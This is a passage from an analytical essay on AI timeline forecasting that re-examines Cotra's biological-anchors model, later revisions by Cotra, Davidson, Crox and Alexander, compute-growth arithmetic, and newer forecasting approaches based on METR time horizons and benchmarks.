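Sempere recommended widening forecasts slightly towards later dates to account for his objection about the environment. He suggested a change of something like 0.1% for someone who tracks their forecast in a spreadsheet and doesn't particularly care about the evolution anchor, and something like 10% for someone who replaces all of Cotra's weight on evolution with much longer timelines. He thought the change could be much larger for people who relied mainly on evolution, and said the anchor was important to him personally. He believed that a literal rerun of evolution would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as humans.

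In the discussion of Sempere's post, one participant replied that adding six orders of magnitude to the anchor would barely affect the result. Another objected that this changed the subject, because the post was about people who use evolution as an upper bound.

The objection is fair, because evolution's 10% weight doesn't measure its other role in the forecast, which is to set the top of the range. Cotra expects the computation required to lie between that of one human lifetime and that of evolution. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls the long-horizon and evolution anchors the "high end" of what might be necessary. If even that much computation becomes affordable this century, the range can persuade someone who has no opinion about neural networks and would otherwise think the requirement is probably more than people will ever be able to afford.

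A forecaster who stops trusting evolution as the top of the range should therefore reconsider the 10% that Cotra reserves for requirements above all her anchors. If they double it to 20% and shrink the weights on the six anchors in proportion, the forecast falls from 47% to 42% for 2050 and from 78% to 69% for 2100. The median moves four to eleven years later, depending on how quickly the forecast rises after 2052. This change is bigger than any that raising the evolution requirement alone can produce, and the 10-point limit doesn't apply to it.

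Ahuja and Schmidt suggest that people sceptical of AI may prefer estimates near this upper end. In 2023, they also thought Cotra's report had become less informative over the previous two years, because AI capabilities had grown and forecasters could extrapolate from them, with less need of a rough starting point from biology.

### The dates move earlier

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040, giving it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. One reader pointed out that the rise in probability in these figures slows surprisingly sharply, from 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 to 1 point a year over the following decade.

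She later shortened her timelines again. The original model had given about 5% by 2028 and 10% by 2031 or 2032, and another reader found that her new probabilities were about five times higher. This comparison exaggerates the change somewhat, because the newer forecast was for a weaker milestone than transformative AI. The original model also predicted when training would become affordable, and a developer would still need time to carry out the training.

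By 2026 Cotra was working at METR, which tests what AI systems can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes about half the time. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra reviews a forecast she made that January. Claude Opus 4.5 then had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks, and her median guess for the best model at the end of the year was 24 hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The uncertainty ran from 5 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks that long, but the model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra raised her end-of-year guess to more than 100 hours.

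Cotra put the chance that AI would take over all AI research and development by the end of 2026 at about 10%, and thought this was a lot more likely within the next three or five years. A summary of her January forecasts on Planned Obsolescence also gives a 5% chance of AI that outperforms top human experts by the end of 2026. These milestones differ from her 2020 definition of transformative AI, so the figures don't translate directly into a new median.

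In 2020 Cotra expected her model to overestimate the probability of transformative AI by early dates, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation would slow AI down. She also expected it to underestimate the probability by late dates, because researchers would have found other routes by then. Her later revisions have gone against her expectation about early dates, but nobody can score the forecast until transformative AI arrives or much more time passes.

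### Davidson and Crox

Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach in 2023 with a model in which AI systems speed up AI research before they can do everything. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson expects AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander says that accounting for this acceleration of research moved the forecast's median from 2053 to 2043.

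John Crox updated the model in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), where he gives its original date for full economic automation as around 2040. He made two changes:

1. He raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5 times a year to about 12 times, using Epoch AI's data. Physical computation in the largest training runs was growing four to five times a year, and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient.
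2. He lowered the computation needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms.

The second change comes from observing AI systems. Crox estimated that the best models of late 2024 used about 10^27 effective FLOP and could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had assumed a gap of about six orders of magnitude between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them. The new requirement is the 2024 models' effective FLOP scaled up by the rest of that gap.

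| Changes to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox then averaged over more and less cautious scenarios and settled on about 2030. He acknowledges that his figure of 2.5% is hard to check, and his conservative scenario raises the requirement back to 10^35 FLOP. But the table shows that the requirement mattered at least as much as the growth rate, and Crox reduced it 5,000-fold without using any new biological evidence.

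### What Alexander thinks went wrong

Alexander concluded in 2026 that Cotra's method was mostly right but that she had badly underestimated one number, the rate of algorithmic progress. He puts it at 200% a year, compared with the 30% that Cotra and Davidson expected. He found her predictions about AI spending and the price of computation roughly correct.

Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match an early image-recognition network fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, reasoning that researchers can improve quickly on a narrow benchmark by aiming directly at it, but cannot yet aim directly at transformative AI. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other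 main part of the model.

Her adjustment made the estimate worse, but the study's own rate would also have been too slow. Halving every 16 months is about a 1.7-fold improvement a year, well short of threefold. Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already made the obvious improvements on the easy task of matching an old image-recognition network, and that efficiency rises faster on harder tasks.

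Alexander gives the actual growth of effective compute as a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with an expected 3.6. The 10.7 is close to Crox's 12, but the 3.6 looks like a slip, because Alexander gives the same number for the actual growth of physical computation, and Crox gives the expected growth of effective compute as 2.5. Cotra's assumptions are consistent with Crox's figure. Her price and spending trends imply that physical computation grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year, and multiplying by 1.3 to 1.4 for better algorithms gives 2.4 to 2.6.

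Alexander says that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. This seems too strong, though that estimate was probably the largest single error. Compared with Cotra's long-run rates, faster algorithms account for only a little over half of the gap between 2.5 and 10.7 on a logarithmic scale, and faster growth in physical computation accounts for the rest. (Cotra did expect physical computation to grow unusually fast until 2025.) Alexander also reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but those numbers alone gave late 2034, and the earlier date also depends on the lower requirement.

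Algorithmic progress is hard to measure. Crox warns that better algorithms may not multiply the value of computation by a fixed amount, and that some improvements for one family of models don't carry over to the next.

Alexander gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's report has 10^41. Ahuja and Schmidt list 10^45 as Erdil's estimate from the Earth's energy supply, so Alexander may have confused the two. On the bell curve used above, the higher figure would only lower Cotra's forecast for 2100 from 78% to 75%.

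Alexander found that the choice of anchors hardly mattered. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and the model's dates barely change if a forecaster keeps only the anchor that assumes an AI the size of a human brain, learning from tasks that last hours to days. He couldn't tell whether the method had worked as intended or Cotra had been lucky.

### Fourteen orders of magnitude

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's model Grok 4. Cotra's evolution total is 2 × 10^14 times larger. The time needed to close that gap is

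log(2 × 10^14) / log(yearly growth)

| Yearly growth | What grows at this rate | Years to reach 10^41 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Effective compute, as earlier forecasters expected | 36 | 2061 |
| 3.6 times | Physical computation in recent years | 26 | 2051 |
| 10.7 times | Effective compute in recent years | 14 | 2039 |

Newer models have probably used more computation than Grok 4, but a run ten times larger would bring these dates forward by only one to two and a half years.

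Only the middle row describes someone performing 10^41 operations, which is very unlikely to happen by 2051. Crox expects energy shortages to become a serious constraint at around 10^29 FLOP, data shortages at about 10^30, and communication delays inside data centres at about 10^31. If the largest runs keep growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, they would reach the first of these limits around the end of 2029.

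Another problem with the 2039 date is that it assumes algorithms keep improving threefold every year. At that pace, they would reach Cotra's 100,000-fold cap for this anchor around 2030, and developers would still need a training run of 10^36 physical FLOP. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach that size around 2042, and the run would far exceed all of Crox's limits.

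Models trained with a tiny fraction of evolution's estimated total computation are already quite capable. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that the best ones often complete software tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. They do much less well at long, messy work such as running a shop. METR's rule of thumb for tasks near the limit of what models can do half the time is that models always succeed on a third of them, sometimes succeed on another third and never succeed on the rest.

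This makes 10^41 FLOP look much too high as a best estimate. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, the frontier in 2026 is at roughly 10^30 FLOP of effective compute. Under the bell curve, there is only a 2% chance that this much would be enough for transformative AI. This comparison isn't decisive, because no model has yet had an effect like that of the Industrial Revolution. The anchor's distribution is also so wide that even success in 2030, at about 10^34 FLOP of effective compute, would have had about a one in ten chance.

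Progress so far is compatible with 10^41 FLOP as an upper bound, but it doesn't support the argument behind the bound. If developers build transformative AI with 10^32 FLOP by training neural networks on data that people produced, they will have shown that 10^41 FLOP is enough, but not whether rerunning evolution would work. That question would matter to forecasters again if AI progress stalled for decades.

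### What forecasters use now

Many current forecasts keep Cotra's idea of effective compute but replace the biological anchors. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's original model used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute that this milestone requires. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the group moved its dates slightly earlier again in the Q2.5 update.

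Kokotajlo recalls changing each parameter in Cotra's original spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people must be starting with an intuition and choosing parameters to fit it. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed they still played a central part.

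Other forecasters track AI performance directly. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index. The best models have gained 14 points a year on it since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Wiblin also considers revenue, which shows whether customers find AI worth paying for. Anthropic's revenue grew so fast in the first half of 2026 that, if the trend continued, it would reach the size of the world economy in early 2028.

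That extrapolation is absurd, and the others have weaknesses too. METR's tasks are mostly well-specified software problems, which AI companies have worked especially hard to train their models on. The people whose times METR uses for comparison were new to the code, and Wiblin thinks someone familiar with it might sometimes need only a tenth as long. The best models have also reached the top of METR's scale. Still, these measures come from the systems forecasters are trying to predict, so forecasters can use new results to correct them within months.

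Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that the central estimates from prediction markets and computation-based models now fall in the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. The survey's respondents put the full automation of labour at 2116. Sarma and colleagues warn that all these methods share significant limitations, and that the field has no resolved forecasts of general AI to check them against.
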